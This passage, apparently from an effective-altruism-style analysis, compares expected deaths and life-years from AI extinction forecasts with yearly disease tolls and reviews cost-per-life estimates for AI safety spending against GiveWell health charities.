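Less than three months earlier, even the member who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Several of the group's simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

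These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but the formulas require the dates on which people might die. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (November 2026) distinguished three dates: when particular abilities arrive, when people can no longer change the outcome, and when everyone is dead. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought it possible but unlikely that humanity would lose control that year, and warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration could move the dates a lot.

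People might die many years after AI takes control. If AI took control in 2028 but the industrial expansion that Greenblatt describes killed people only in 2045, an analyst should base the estimate on the number of today's people still alive in 2045.

The adjustment is smaller for forecasts that place more of the risk in the near future. If the whole 10% risk fell in 2028, expected deaths would be about 820 million and the expected loss about 36 billion life-years, close to the unadjusted figures. If instead 6% fell within the next ten years and the other 4% were spread evenly from then until 2100, the figures would be about 660 million deaths and 24 billion life-years.

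For the same reason, Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% risk within a decade needs little correction. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, the minimum falls from 830 million expected deaths to about 800 million, a change that matters far less than whether his 10% is right.

Earlier dates might also increase the total risk, because researchers would have less time to make the technology safe. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and call for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

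A slowdown would reduce expected deaths from AI among people alive today even if it did nothing to make AI safer. Suppose it moved a 10% risk of extinction from 2028 to 2048. Expected deaths from AI would fall from about 820 million to 660 million, but only because many people would die of other causes first. The expected loss of life-years would fall from 36 billion to 21 billion. This second reduction is a real benefit, because it consists of the years people would live between 2028 and 2048 with the danger postponed. Life-years are therefore the better measure for comparing early and late risks.

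### One person's risk of dying young

The same method can estimate one person's risk. In *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a 23-year-old man living in the UK and blogging as AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022) calculated his chance of dying by 2052. Like Nanda, he wanted to show that people could care about AI risk without accepting longtermism.

He used three inputs:

- the researcher Ajeya Cotra's probabilities, year by year, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work
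- a 7.9% chance that AGI would lead to an existential catastrophe, which he took from Carlsmith's report
- UK actuarial tables, which give the chance of dying at each age.

Together these gave a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI within thirty years and a 5.3% chance of dying of anything else. If he did die in that time, the chance that AI would be the cause was:

3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3) = 41%

No single ordinary cause accounted for more than about a quarter of the 5.3%, so AI came out as his most likely cause of early death. The 41% is a share of his risk of dying by 2052, which was only about 9% even with AI included.

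The author warned that the AI figures were quite possibly much too high, because almost everyone who had made a serious estimate was already worried about AI risk. He also assumed that AGI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived, and that UK death rates would stay the same. His own guesses were more pessimistic than the inputs he used. He thought there was a 25% chance that AGI would lead to catastrophe, and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2040.

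The commenter nostalgebraist pointed out that the calculation for AI included futures in which the man had already died of something else, which is the kind of mistake the survival adjustment fixes. Correcting it makes little difference for someone so young. He had about a 95% chance of surviving other causes for the full thirty years, so the 3.7% could not fall below about 3.5%.

Another reader pointed out a larger problem: Carlsmith's figure is not a chance of death. If a takeover killed half of all people, as Greenblatt later guessed it would, the man's risk of dying from AI would be about 1.9%. AI would then account for about 26% of his risk of dying by 2052.

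The comparison also left out other catastrophes. A reader added nuclear war, assuming a 0.39% chance each year of an exchange between the United States and Russia and a 50% chance that any given person in Britain would die in it. Over thirty years, that gives a risk of death of almost 6%, which is higher than either the risk from AI or the risk from all ordinary causes combined. The author accepted that he had been thinking too much about extinction and too little about disasters that kill only some people. With nuclear war included, AI accounts for about a quarter of the man's risk of death and is no longer the most likely cause.

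Nostalgebraist also questioned whether the 41% should motivate anyone. People who die young are more likely to have died in a bus accident than of Alzheimer's disease, but this is no reason for a young person to care more about buses. The calculation would suit only someone who did not value their life after 2052. Over a whole lifetime, the chance of dying of something else approaches 100%, while the chance of dying because of AI could never exceed 7.9% with these inputs. The author largely agreed, and added that one person can do so little about the risk that self-interest would not justify working on it. But he argued that dying young takes away many more years of life. Someone who avoids a fatal bus accident might live another 60 years, whereas someone who avoids dying of Alzheimer's will probably die of something else soon afterwards.

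The longest dispute was about comparing a guess with actuarial data. A critic objected that the ordinary death rates came from counting real deaths, while the AI figure predicted something that had never happened, so charting them together made them look equally reliable. The author answered that the actuarial figures were predictions too, since they assumed thirty years without major wars, worse pandemics or medical progress. He agreed that they were more reliable, but thought it reasonable to compare two estimates of the same thing even if one was much less certain.

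Another critic wanted the chart to show the uncertainty. If the true risk from AI could be ten times higher or lower than 3.7%, its share of the man's risk of dying by 2052 could be anywhere from 6% to 87%. The critic thought that range was too wide for anyone to say AI was the most likely cause of his death. The author doubted that a range around a probability had a clear meaning and thought it could make guesswork look more rigorous than it was.

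The critic was right about the headline, because a claim about the most likely cause needs better evidence than this. But uncertainty alone does not justify a lower number. Someone who thought risks of 0.37%, 3.7% and 37% were equally likely would average them to 13.7%, well above the original figure.

More recent estimates give an even wider range. At current worldwide death rates, about 1.5% of people aged 23 will die within ten years. If AI adds a 10% risk over the same period, it accounts for about 87% of their total risk. If the superforecasters' 0.38% risk is spread evenly to 2100, AI accounts for about 3%. A 70-year-old has about a 31% chance of dying of other causes within ten years, so a 10% risk from AI would be about a quarter of the total.

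## Comparing the estimate with the yearly toll of disease

Deaths from disease provide a familiar scale for judging the estimate of 83 million expected deaths. About 64 million people die each year from all causes. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates death and illness in every country, attributes about 19 million deaths in 2023 to cardiovascular disease, which includes heart attacks and strokes, and about 10 million to cancer. It estimates the total burden of disease and injury that year at about 2.8 billion DALYs, including about 440 million from cardiovascular disease and about 270 million from cancer.

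More recent figures are available for some infectious diseases. Tuberculosis killed 1.13 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's (WHO) annual survey, reported in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026). AIDS-related illnesses killed 570,000 people that year, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026). Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to WHO figures published by UN News (2025). The tuberculosis and AIDS totals overlap slightly because someone with HIV who dies of tuberculosis can be counted in both.

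### How researchers measure disease burdens

These numbers are estimates because many deaths go unrecorded or are recorded without a reliable cause. Health ministries in 187 countries and areas send tuberculosis data to the WHO each year. They reported 8.4 million new diagnoses in 2025, while the WHO estimated that 10.6 million people had developed the disease (Smith, 2026, *WHO report*). The other 2.2 million either never got a diagnosis or got one that nobody reported.

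The gap can be larger for malaria. Burkina Faso is among the ten countries with the most malaria cases and deaths, but reported only about 3,500 deaths in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). That is less than 0.6% of the WHO's estimate of malaria deaths worldwide, which suggests that official counts miss many of the people malaria kills.

Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, set out how researchers calculate the two parts of a DALY total:

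years lost to early death = deaths at each age × standard life expectancy at that age

years lost to illness = people living with each effect of a disease × its disability weight

The standard life expectancy is the same for every country and comes from the lowest death rates observed anywhere, so a newborn's death counts as almost 90 years lost, even in a country where most people die much younger. A disability weight runs from zero for full health to one for a condition as bad as death. When someone has two conditions, the researchers multiply the fractions of full health that each would leave. With weights of 0.2 and 0.3, the person keeps 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of full health and loses 0.44 of a year for each year lived, slightly less than the 0.5 that adding the weights would give.

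The Global Burden of Disease project covered 106 conditions in 1993 and now covers 375. Bhutta (2025) wrote in a journal editorial, *Global Burden of Disease 2023*, that this expansion had created new challenges for the project's accuracy and completeness. Each new edition also re-estimates every year back to 1990, so the figure for a given year can change long afterward.

### Putting both on the same period

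The main error in these comparisons is to set several decades of expected deaths from AI against a single year of deaths from a disease. A 1% risk from AI amounts to 83 million expected deaths by 2100. Malaria kills 610,000 people a year, and at that rate it would kill about 45 million by 2100. Over the same 74 years, then, the AI risk is less than twice as large as malaria. It appears 136 times as large only when the 83 million is divided by one year of malaria deaths.

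An analyst can avoid the error by multiplying the disease deaths by the number of years, as in that example, or by dividing the expected deaths from AI:

83 million ÷ 74 years = 1.1 million expected deaths a year

A 1% risk of extinction by 2100 amounts to about as many expected deaths a year as tuberculosis causes. If the same 1% risk applied to the next ten years alone, it would amount to 8.3 million expected deaths a year, somewhat fewer than cancer causes. A 10% risk within ten years would amount to 83 million a year, more than now occur from all causes combined.

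A forecast that gives no period can't be compared with the yearly toll of disease. Geoffrey Irving's estimate of a 50% risk of extinction, for example, would mean 415 million expected deaths a year if spread over ten years, but 56 million a year over 74.

### Break-even probabilities

The calculation can also run backwards, from the deaths a disease causes to the probability of extinction that would match them. The two are equal when:

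probability × population ÷ years = yearly deaths from the disease

Rearranging this gives the break-even probability:

break-even probability = yearly deaths × years ÷ population

For tuberculosis up to 2100, that is 1.13 million × 74 ÷ 8.3 billion, or about 1%. The table gives the result for each cause, assuming its yearly deaths stay the same and the AI catastrophe kills everyone.

| Cause of death | Deaths a year | Break-even risk by 2100 | Break-even risk within ten years |
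|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 64 million | 57% | 7.7% |
| Cardiovascular disease | 19 million | 17% | 2.3% |
| Cancer | 10 million | 9% | 1.2% |
| Tuberculosis | 1.13 million | 1.0% | 0.14% |
| Malaria | 610,000 | 0.54% | 0.07% |
| HIV | 570,000 | 0.51% | 0.07% |

Each of these probabilities, divided by the number of years, is the share of the world's population that the disease kills in a year. Tuberculosis kills about one person in 7,300 each year, so expected deaths from AI match deaths from tuberculosis if there is a 1 in 7,300 chance each year that AI kills everyone. If the catastrophe would kill only half of all people, every probability in the table doubles.

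Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% risk within a decade is above the break-even probability for all causes of death combined. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100, which is three times the break-even probability for tuberculosis and a third of the one for cancer. The superforecasters' 0.38% is below every probability in the 2100 column. Their forecast implies about 430,000 expected deaths a year from AI extinction, fewer than from malaria or HIV.

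Including catastrophes that kill only some people changes that last result. The superforecasters' medians then implied between 46 million and 177 million expected deaths by 2100, or roughly 0.6 to 2.4 million a year. The lower figure is about the yearly death toll of malaria, and the higher one is about twice that of tuberculosis. For the AI experts, the range is about 4 to 13 million a year.

### Counting the same people on both sides

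The table leaves out the survival adjustment, which accounts for people who will die of other causes before a catastrophe happens. Including it raises the risk needed to match the toll of a given disease. If the risk is spread evenly up to 2100, the break-even probability for tuberculosis rises from 1.0% to about 1.7%. If the risk is spread over ten years, the change is too small to matter.

But that correction adjusts only the AI side. Many of the people whom disease will kill before 2100 have not been born yet, and a strict count of the present generation would have to leave them out too. This makes a large difference for malaria, which mostly kills young children. In Burkina Faso, children under five made up about 1,300 of just under 2,000 recorded malaria deaths in 2025. *DRC records nearly 30,000 malaria deaths in 2025* (Boechat, 2026) cites the WHO's view that young children bear the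 heaviest burden across Africa.

Within five years, almost every child under five will have been born after the estimate was made. If two-thirds of malaria's victims worldwide are under five, about half of the people it kills over the next ten years have not been born yet. Leaving out these unborn victims would halve malaria's ten-year break-even probability, to about 0.04%. Cardiovascular disease and cancer, by contrast, mostly kill older people, so yearly deaths from them among today's population would rise for several decades as that population aged.

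Few people would want to exclude a baby who dies of malaria in 2028 just because she was born in 2027. Under the wider person-affecting view, her death counts, as does the death of anyone born after 2026 whom an AI catastrophe kills. The simple table is close to right on this view. If anything, its probabilities are slightly too high, because the population is still growing.

### The comparison in life-years

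A count of deaths treats a two-year-old and an 80-year-old alike. Malaria's victims lose more years of life than most, while an AI catastrophe would kill people of every age, so counting life-years instead of deaths raises malaria's toll relative to AI's.

To get a rough figure, suppose that two-thirds of the people malaria kills are young children who would otherwise have lived another 70 years, and that the rest would have lived another 45. The average loss is about 62 years, and the total is:

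610,000 × 62 years = 38 million life-years a year

People alive today have an average of 45 years left to live, or about 372 billion years in total. A 1% risk of extinction by 2100 therefore means an expected loss of 3.72 billion life-years, or about 50 million a year, which is a third more than malaria causes. The same risk's expected deaths are nearly twice malaria's. Counting life-years instead of deaths therefore raises the extinction risk needed to match malaria's toll, from 0.54% to about 0.75% for extinction by 2100 and from 0.07% to 0.10% for extinction within ten years.

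Diseases of old age look smaller when measured in life-years. Cardiovascular disease causes about 23 DALYs for each death, even with years of illness included. Comparing that number with a catastrophe requires the same standard life expectancy for both. The 45 years in the malaria example come from actual death rates, but the standard used for DALYs assumes longer lives and would give people alive today an average of about 55 years each. On that basis, the break-even probability by 2100 is about 7% for cardiovascular disease and 4% for cancer, less than half the values in the table. For all causes combined, it is about 45%.

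Both measures are legitimate, and the choice between them is partly moral. Deaths are the right measure for someone who thinks every death is equally bad, but someone who thinks it's worse to die at two than at 80 should use life-years, and will rank malaria higher and heart disease lower relative to AI.

### Objections to the comparison

As with the 23-year-old's calculation, one objection is that the two numbers rest on very different evidence. The errors in disease estimates are limited. UNAIDS gives a range of 430,000 to 780,000 for AIDS-related deaths in 2025, which puts the break-even probability by 2100 between 0.38% and 0.70%. Forecasts of extinction from AI range from zero to more than 10% within a decade. Nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison therefore comes from the AI forecasts.

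Disease deaths also recur every year. Tuberculosis will kill about a million people next year whatever happens with AI, whereas the 1.1 million deaths a year from a 1% risk of extinction is only an average. Health agencies can see whether disease deaths went up or down and change what they do, as they could when COVID set back progress against tuberculosis, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.

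Some people would also rather save a few lives with near certainty than accept a 99% chance that their work was unnecessary. The arithmetic can't reflect that preference, because it gives equal weight to every expected death.

#### Changing death rates

The break-even table assumes that diseases will keep killing people at the present rate for 74 years, which is unlikely. AIDS-related deaths fell from 2.1 million in 2004 to 570,000 in 2025. Using the 2004 figure would have given HIV a break-even probability of 1.9%, almost four times the current one. Tuberculosis deaths fell by 35% between 2015 and 2025. If they kept falling at that pace, the disease would kill about 25 million people by 2100 instead of 84 million, and its break-even probability would drop from 1% to 0.3%.

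Such trends can stop or reverse. Malaria deaths rose slightly in 2024, and resistance to the main drugs is spreading in Africa. International funding for HIV fell by 18% in 2025, and UNAIDS warns in *Funding cuts put uneven HIV progress in Asia and the Pacific* (2026) that cuts to prevention could bring the epidemic back. Deaths from cardiovascular disease and cancer may well rise even if treatment improves. Hay and colleagues found that the total burden of non-communicable diseases had risen sharply, mainly because populations had grown and aged.

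The ten-year column is more reliable because death rates have less time to change. Even so, they can change quickly. In Burkina Faso, recorded malaria deaths fell by 44% between 2024 and 2025.

#### Total burden and preventable burden

More money could prevent only part of a disease's total burden. Everyone dies eventually, so no budget could prevent all of the 64 million deaths that occur each year. Someone saved from a heart attack at 85 may die of cancer at 88. Hay and colleagues attribute almost half of the world's disease burden to risk factors that people could in principle change, such as smoking, high blood pressure and air pollution. Their estimate doesn't measure how much of that half a given programme could remove.

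Current tolls also leave out deaths that existing programmes already prevent. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports that mosquito nets, vaccines and other measures helped avert about 1 million deaths in 2024. Without them, malaria might have killed about 1.6 million people that year instead of 610,000, and its break-even probability by 2100 would be about 1.4%. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) notes that rising living standards and urbanisation have probably helped too. A disease's death toll may therefore be low because the disease was never very dangerous or because people are spending a lot to contain it.

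Estimates of AI risk have the same ambiguity. A forecaster who gives a 1% risk may be assuming that companies and governments will work hard on safety, in which case the risk without that work would be higher. Another may be assuming that nobody does anything more. Neither estimate shows how many deaths an extra million dollars would prevent. Researchers can estimate that for malaria from trials and past programmes, but for AI they would also have to guess how far the money would reduce the risk.

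### Reasons for making the comparison anyway

Governments and donors already divide limited money between diseases and other dangers. Grace's defence of her survey also applies here, because refusing to compare AI with malaria only leaves the judgement about their relative size unstated.

Break-even probabilities are useful here because it is easier to judge whether a risk is above a threshold than to estimate it exactly. AI is a larger threat than tuberculosis over the next ten years if the risk of extinction is above 0.14%, or about 1 in 700. Two people who put that risk at 1% and 10% would therefore agree that AI is the larger threat. Their disagreement would affect the comparison only if one of their estimates were below 0.14%.

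Health statistics also include many deaths that nobody has observed directly. The million malaria deaths averted in 2024 are the difference between what happened and a model of what would otherwise have happened. Deaths from air pollution also have to be estimated, because death certificates usually list heart disease or a stroke as the cause. Researchers estimate pollution's share by combining how much of it people breathe with how much it raises the risk of each disease. A critic can fairly reply that those estimates draw on thousands of studies of real people, while no study has observed an AI catastrophe.

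The Global Burden of Disease study's method for handling uneven evidence would suit this comparison. For many links between a risk factor and a disease, the researchers calculate a cautious estimate, close to the low end of what the data allow, and convert it into a rating from one to five stars. Readers can then see both how large a danger might be and how well supported the number is. A forecast of extinction from AI would presumably get one star.

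A cautious estimate for AI might use the superforecasters' 0.38%. This gives about 430,000 expected deaths a year without the survival adjustment, three-quarters as many as HIV causes, and about 260,000 with it. Both numbers are well below the toll of tuberculosis and far below that of cancer, but they are still comparable to the tolls of dangers on which the world spends billions of dollars a year. The HIV response in low- and middle-income countries alone had $17.6 billion available in 2025.

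## Working out what it costs to save one life

No donor can remove a whole problem, so where the next dollar should go depends on how much of a problem it would remove, not just on how many people the problem kills. Cardiovascular disease kills about 31 times as many people as malaria. Yet GiveWell, a research organisation that looks for the programmes that do the most good per dollar, has two malaria programmes among its four top recommendations and none for heart disease.

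For AI, the calculation is:

cost per life saved = spending ÷ (reduction in risk × people alive)

The reduction in risk has to be measured in percentage points. A 1% risk of extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths. If $1 billion lowered that risk to 0.99%, a cut of 0.01 percentage points, it would save 830,000 expected lives at about $1,200 each. If it lowered the risk only to 0.9999%, each life would cost about $120,000 to save.

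### The reduction needed to match health charities

At $5,000 a life, $1 billion given to health charities saves 200,000 people. To match that, AI safety work costing $1 billion would have to reduce the risk of extinction by:

200,000 ÷ 8.3 billion = 0.0024 percentage points

That is about one chance in 41,500. How large a share of the risk this represents depends on how large the risk was to begin with:

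| Risk of extinction before the spending | Relative cut needed from $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.63% |
| 1% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.024% |

The threshold rises if many people alive today would die of other causes first. If the risk is the same every year until 2100, the threshold is about 0.0041 percentage points. It also rises if the donor counts life-years, because health charities mostly save young children. If saving a life costs $5,000 and each malaria death loses 62 years, as estimated earlier, a year of life costs about $80, and $1 billion buys 12.4 million years. People alive today have about 372 billion years left between them, so to match that, AI safety would need to cut the risk of immediate extinction by 0.0033 percentage points.

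All these thresholds are tiny, but not necessarily easy to reach. Nobody could detect a change of one in 41,500 in the risk of an event that has never happened, so a donor has to rely on someone's judgement that the money would reduce the risk by that much.

### The current price of saving a life

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists the average cost of saving one life through grants made from 2022 to 2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. A net costs about $6, but most children who sleep under one would have survived without it, so saving one life takes about 900 nets.

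More recent totals give a similar cost per life. In 2025 GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes it expects to save 86,000 lives, according to its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* and related posts from 2026. That is just under $5,000 per life. GiveWell adds that 71% of the money went to work outside its top charities, such as treating malnutrition and supplying iron, which has benefits besides preventing deaths.

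The average cost per life saved can mislead someone deciding where to give next. GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) imagines a charity that can spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, at $5,000 per life saved, and another $2 million where there is less malaria, at $8,000. The average is about $6,700, but once the charity has received the first million, saving another life costs $8,000. Estimated costs also vary between real grants. Two grants for malaria medicine in March 2024 had estimated costs of $3,500 per life saved in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo.

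GiveWell expects its grants to exceed $1 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, and aims to spend at least $2.5 billion on malaria from 2027 to 2032. It warns that fast growth could quickly use up the cheapest opportunities. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) already implies a higher cost of roughly $10,000 per life, crediting more than $1 billion of past funding with saving over 100,000 lives. At that cost, AI safety spending would need to cut the risk by only 0.0012 percentage points per $1 billion to match. For now, $5,000 is a reasonable benchmark, and doubling it would change the comparison far less than the uncertainty in the AI estimates does.

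### Lewis's estimate

When Lewis wrote *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, he knew of no earlier attempt to price the reduction of extinction risk without counting future generations. He considered extinction from any cause, and his calculation has four steps:

1. Extinction tomorrow would cost the 7.6 billion people then alive 247 billion life-years.
2. The risk of extinction is 1% over the century, spread evenly, so it is 0.01% in any one year.
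3. Spending $1 billion a year cuts that risk by a relative 1%, from 0.01% to 0.0099%.
4. One year's spending therefore removes one chance in a million of losing 247 billion life-years. That saves 247,000 expected life-years at about $4,000 each.

Lewis's own figure for the last step was slightly higher, at about 330,000 life-years, or $3,000 per life-year. But his model used ranges instead of single numbers, and gave costs from $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year, with a mean of $9,200.

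Much of the gap between $3,000 and $9,200 probably comes from averaging costs. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save 100,000 or 500,000 life-years. The cost per life-year is then either $10,000 or $2,000, which averages $6,000. But dividing $1 billion by the expected 300,000 life-years gives about $3,300. Someone who wants to save as many expected life-years as possible should use the second method, so the $9,200 figure may make the work look less cost-effective than Lewis's assumptions imply.

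Even the lower figure is far more than a health charity spends to save a year of life. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 7.6 billion people saves 7,600 lives in expectation, at about $130,000 each, which is 26 times GiveWell's price per life.

Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk was "still a good buy", because rich countries pay more than this for an extra year of life through health care, but probably not the best one. He thought people should be suspicious of a result that ranked it best, because longtermists had chosen the cause for its effect on the far future, and it would be a surprising coincidence if it were also the cheapest way to help people alive now. He still thought the result was useful to someone unsure whether future people count. If the work is good on a person-affecting view, giving that view more weight weakens the case for the work less than it would if the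 work were worthless on that view.

#### Testing his inputs

Some of Lewis's inputs have little effect on the result. With today's population of 8.3 billion and an average of 45 years of life left, the simple calculation gives about $2,700 per life-year instead of $4,000. He noted that different assumptions about the shape of his ranges could change the result by a factor of about two.

The risk and the effect of spending matter much more. Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, a hundred times Lewis's number. If $1 billion still reduced the risk by 1% in relative terms, each life-year would cost $27 and each life about $1,200, well below GiveWell's price. On these assumptions, AI safety spending is as cost-effective as health charities when the risk is about 0.24% a year, or 2.4% over a decade.

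But the 1% relative reduction is no better established than the level of risk. Lewis adapted it from a cautious assumption that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie made in their work on preventing biological catastrophes. If spending $1 billion on AI safety achieved a relative reduction of only 0.01%, the cost would return to $120,000 per life even at Hubinger's level of risk.

Lewis thought his numbers for both inputs were conservative compared with what longtermists believed. He pointed out that someone who rejected his result because they thought the risk was much lower, or that the spending would achieve much less, would be disagreeing about facts, not about the moral status of future people.

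### Lifland's $375 per life

Four years later, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who went on to work on *AI 2027*, reached a much lower price. He was responding to Nanda, Alexander and others who had said that existential risk could be a priority without longtermism. Lifland was sceptical, and noticed that none of them had compared the cost of reducing the risk with the cost of the alternatives. His rough figures, which count only people alive now, were:

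| Type of work | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare (converted to human lives) | $450 |
| Biological risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Health charities | $4,500 |

For AI, the sum was:

($100 million × 30 years) ÷ (8 billion × 10% × 1%) = $375

The 10% is Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe. The rest comes from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, which had estimated several years earlier that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland could not tell how long the spending was supposed to last, so he guessed 30 years. He also could not tell whether the 1% was relative or absolute, and chose relative as the more reasonable reading. If it were absolute, each life would cost $37.50.

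Two corrections from earlier raise the cost. Ord's figure includes catastrophes that people survive, so if half of people die, as in Greenblatt's estimate for a takeover, the cost doubles to $750. If the risk is also the same every year until 2100, the survival adjustment raises it to nearly $1,300. Even then, AI safety costs less than a third as much per life saved as health charities.

Lifland still denied that AI safety was a clear winner, because he thought estimates this rough could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, and $4,500 is only 12 times $375. His figure for biological risk depended heavily on his own judgment. Taken at face value, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's research gave him $104,167 per life. He chose $1,000 instead, partly because they had called their assumption conservative and partly because the same work would help against smaller pandemics. Without that adjustment,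 saving a life by reducing biological risk would have appeared to cost 23 times as much as saving one through health charities, rather than less than a quarter as much.

He also suspected that the 80,000 Hours estimate was optimistic. People who work on AI risk have reasons to believe their work is effective, and those who doubt it tend to leave or never join. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that the true effect was probably much smaller, given the projects available to fund. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of those grants, thought even an advantage of 4 to 20 times was not a "slam dunk".

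Alexander had argued that longtermists and other donors would rarely disagree in practice. By his estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world is worth about 7,000 lives now, which health charities could save for $30 million. He thought $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. Lifland replied that this was far from obvious. At the same rate, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost $3 billion, only three times the upper limit one proposed fund had set for its projects.

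#### A target mistaken for a result

The top row of Lifland's table also came from that proposed fund. Linch Zhang, the researcher who proposed it, wanted it to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage point of existential risk removed. Dividing those sums by 800,000 lives gives $125 to $1,250 per life.

One reader objected that this range described what a funder would be willing to pay, not what any project had achieved. A proposal that GiveWell fund only charities that save a life for $500 would not show that such charities exist. The reader also suspected that the range had been set with future generations in mind. If so, it could hardly show what the work was worth if only people alive today are counted.

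Zhang accepted that his numbers assumed longtermist money and goals, but didn't think this made Lifland's use of them clearly wrong, because work chosen to benefit the future could still save the lives of people alive today cheaply. He thought the real disagreement was over how much to penalise estimates for lacking rigour. GiveWell's estimates came from years of dedicated work, while many of his own came from an afternoon of clear thinking and a few less productive days.

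The objection is right about the top row, which should not count as evidence of what donations can do. It doesn't affect the $375, although that figure also rests on judgement rather than measurement.

### Todd's $234 billion and diminishing returns

In 2021, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, asked how much the world could spend on reducing existential risk by one percentage point before health charities became the cheaper way to save lives. His answer was $234 billion, or 78 million lives at $3,000 each. With 8.3 billion people and a cost of $5,000 per life, the figure would now be $415 billion.

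Todd thought the world could achieve the reduction for less than that. The world was then spending under $300 million a year on what he considered the top priorities, so even $200 billion would have been an enormous expansion. He suggested that the first percentage point might cost only $10 billion, which would save lives at about a twentieth of the cost per life of GiveWell's charities.

However, the next percentage point might cost $100 billion or more, and most of the advantage would then be gone. Todd expected the world to spend tens or even hundreds of billions on existential risk over the coming decades. Because donors today can't buy the first improvements again, he guessed that extra donations would achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion. Someone who cared only about people alive today could easily prefer to fund mosquito nets. Todd considered existential risk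 a contender for the top priority even if only present lives counted, and thought that a moderate concern for future generations was enough to put it clearly first.

Lifland was less sure that returns would fall so fast. AI safety was so young that it might have had no easy improvements to use up, and its early work, apart from recruiting, might have achieved nothing or even done harm. Todd agreed, but his best guess was still logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of total spending brings the same reduction in risk. Under that assumption, the ten-billionth dollar reduces risk a tenth as much as the billionth.

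In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) used the same assumption about diminishing returns for work on surviving a collapse of industry. They compared that work with AI safety mainly by its effect on the far future, but also reported that AI safety would save people alive now for between $16 and $12,000 per expected life. This range is for additional money after the field has spent $3 billion, so it excludes the easy early gains.

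Their paper concludes that AI safety saves present lives more cheaply than global health work, for which they used a range of $900 to $7,000 per life. But the two ranges overlap, and the one for AI safety has a higher upper end. They mark the result as unpublished. It comes from their substantially changed version of a model by earlier researchers at Oxford. Together, the changes made AI safety look about twice as cost-effective and the estimate considerably more uncertain.

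The same group found an even lower cost, from $0.20 to $400 per expected life saved, for preparing to feed people after a disaster that reduced world food production by a tenth. Denkenberger had an interest in the result because his own organisation, ALLFED, works on this. But the result still illustrates that a donor who counts only the living has no special reason to favour extinction risks over disasters that would kill a large part of the population.

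Converting all these estimates into the same unit shows where they disagree:

| Source | Cut in risk from $1 billion, in percentage points | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, all extinction risks | 0.0001 | $130,000 |
| Lifland, AI | 0.033 | $375 |
| Todd, first percentage point of existential risk | 0.1 | $130 |
| Todd, next percentage point | 0.01 or less | $1,300 or more |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, AI | 0.001 to 0.8 | $16 to $12,000 |
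| Needed to match health charities | 0.0024 | $5,000 |

The assumed effect of spending $1 billion varies by a factor of about 8,000 across the estimates. Most of them are on the favourable side of the threshold, but they all depend on informed guesses, mostly by people who already took existential risk seriously, so they are not independent evidence that AI safety is cheaper.

### Newer estimates

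In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone had published estimates of how much a $10 million donation to a particular AI safety charity would reduce the risk of extinction. The researcher Michael Dickens answered that nobody could do this with anything near GiveWell's rigour. He said people could make an estimate, but they would have to invent the most important inputs, and changing those would completely change the answer. He still wanted more people to try.

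Others explained why the gap was likely to last. Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before moving to AI safety at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that one study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. AI research methods can go in and out of fashion much faster than that, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one political party. Nanda thought an estimate could be useful if the people making it first stated their assumptions about the world. By April 2026, the only result the funding platform Manifund could point to from its own efforts was an analysis of AI safety YouTube channels.

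*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) illustrates Dickens's point by comparing a low case with a median one. In the low case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and save 0.01% of the life-years at stake. In the median case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and save 2.5%. A year of one researcher's work saves about 40 life-years in the low case and a million in the median case. If that year costs $200,000 (an invented figure), a life-year costs $4,800 in the low case and 20 cents in the median case. GiveWell's price of about $80 per life-year is between the two.

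The other attempt is a calculator by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, described in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*. The student wanted a deliberately sceptical estimate and found that a new graduate entering AI safety would do as much good as someone giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. The main assumptions were:

- a 0.75% risk of an AI catastrophe
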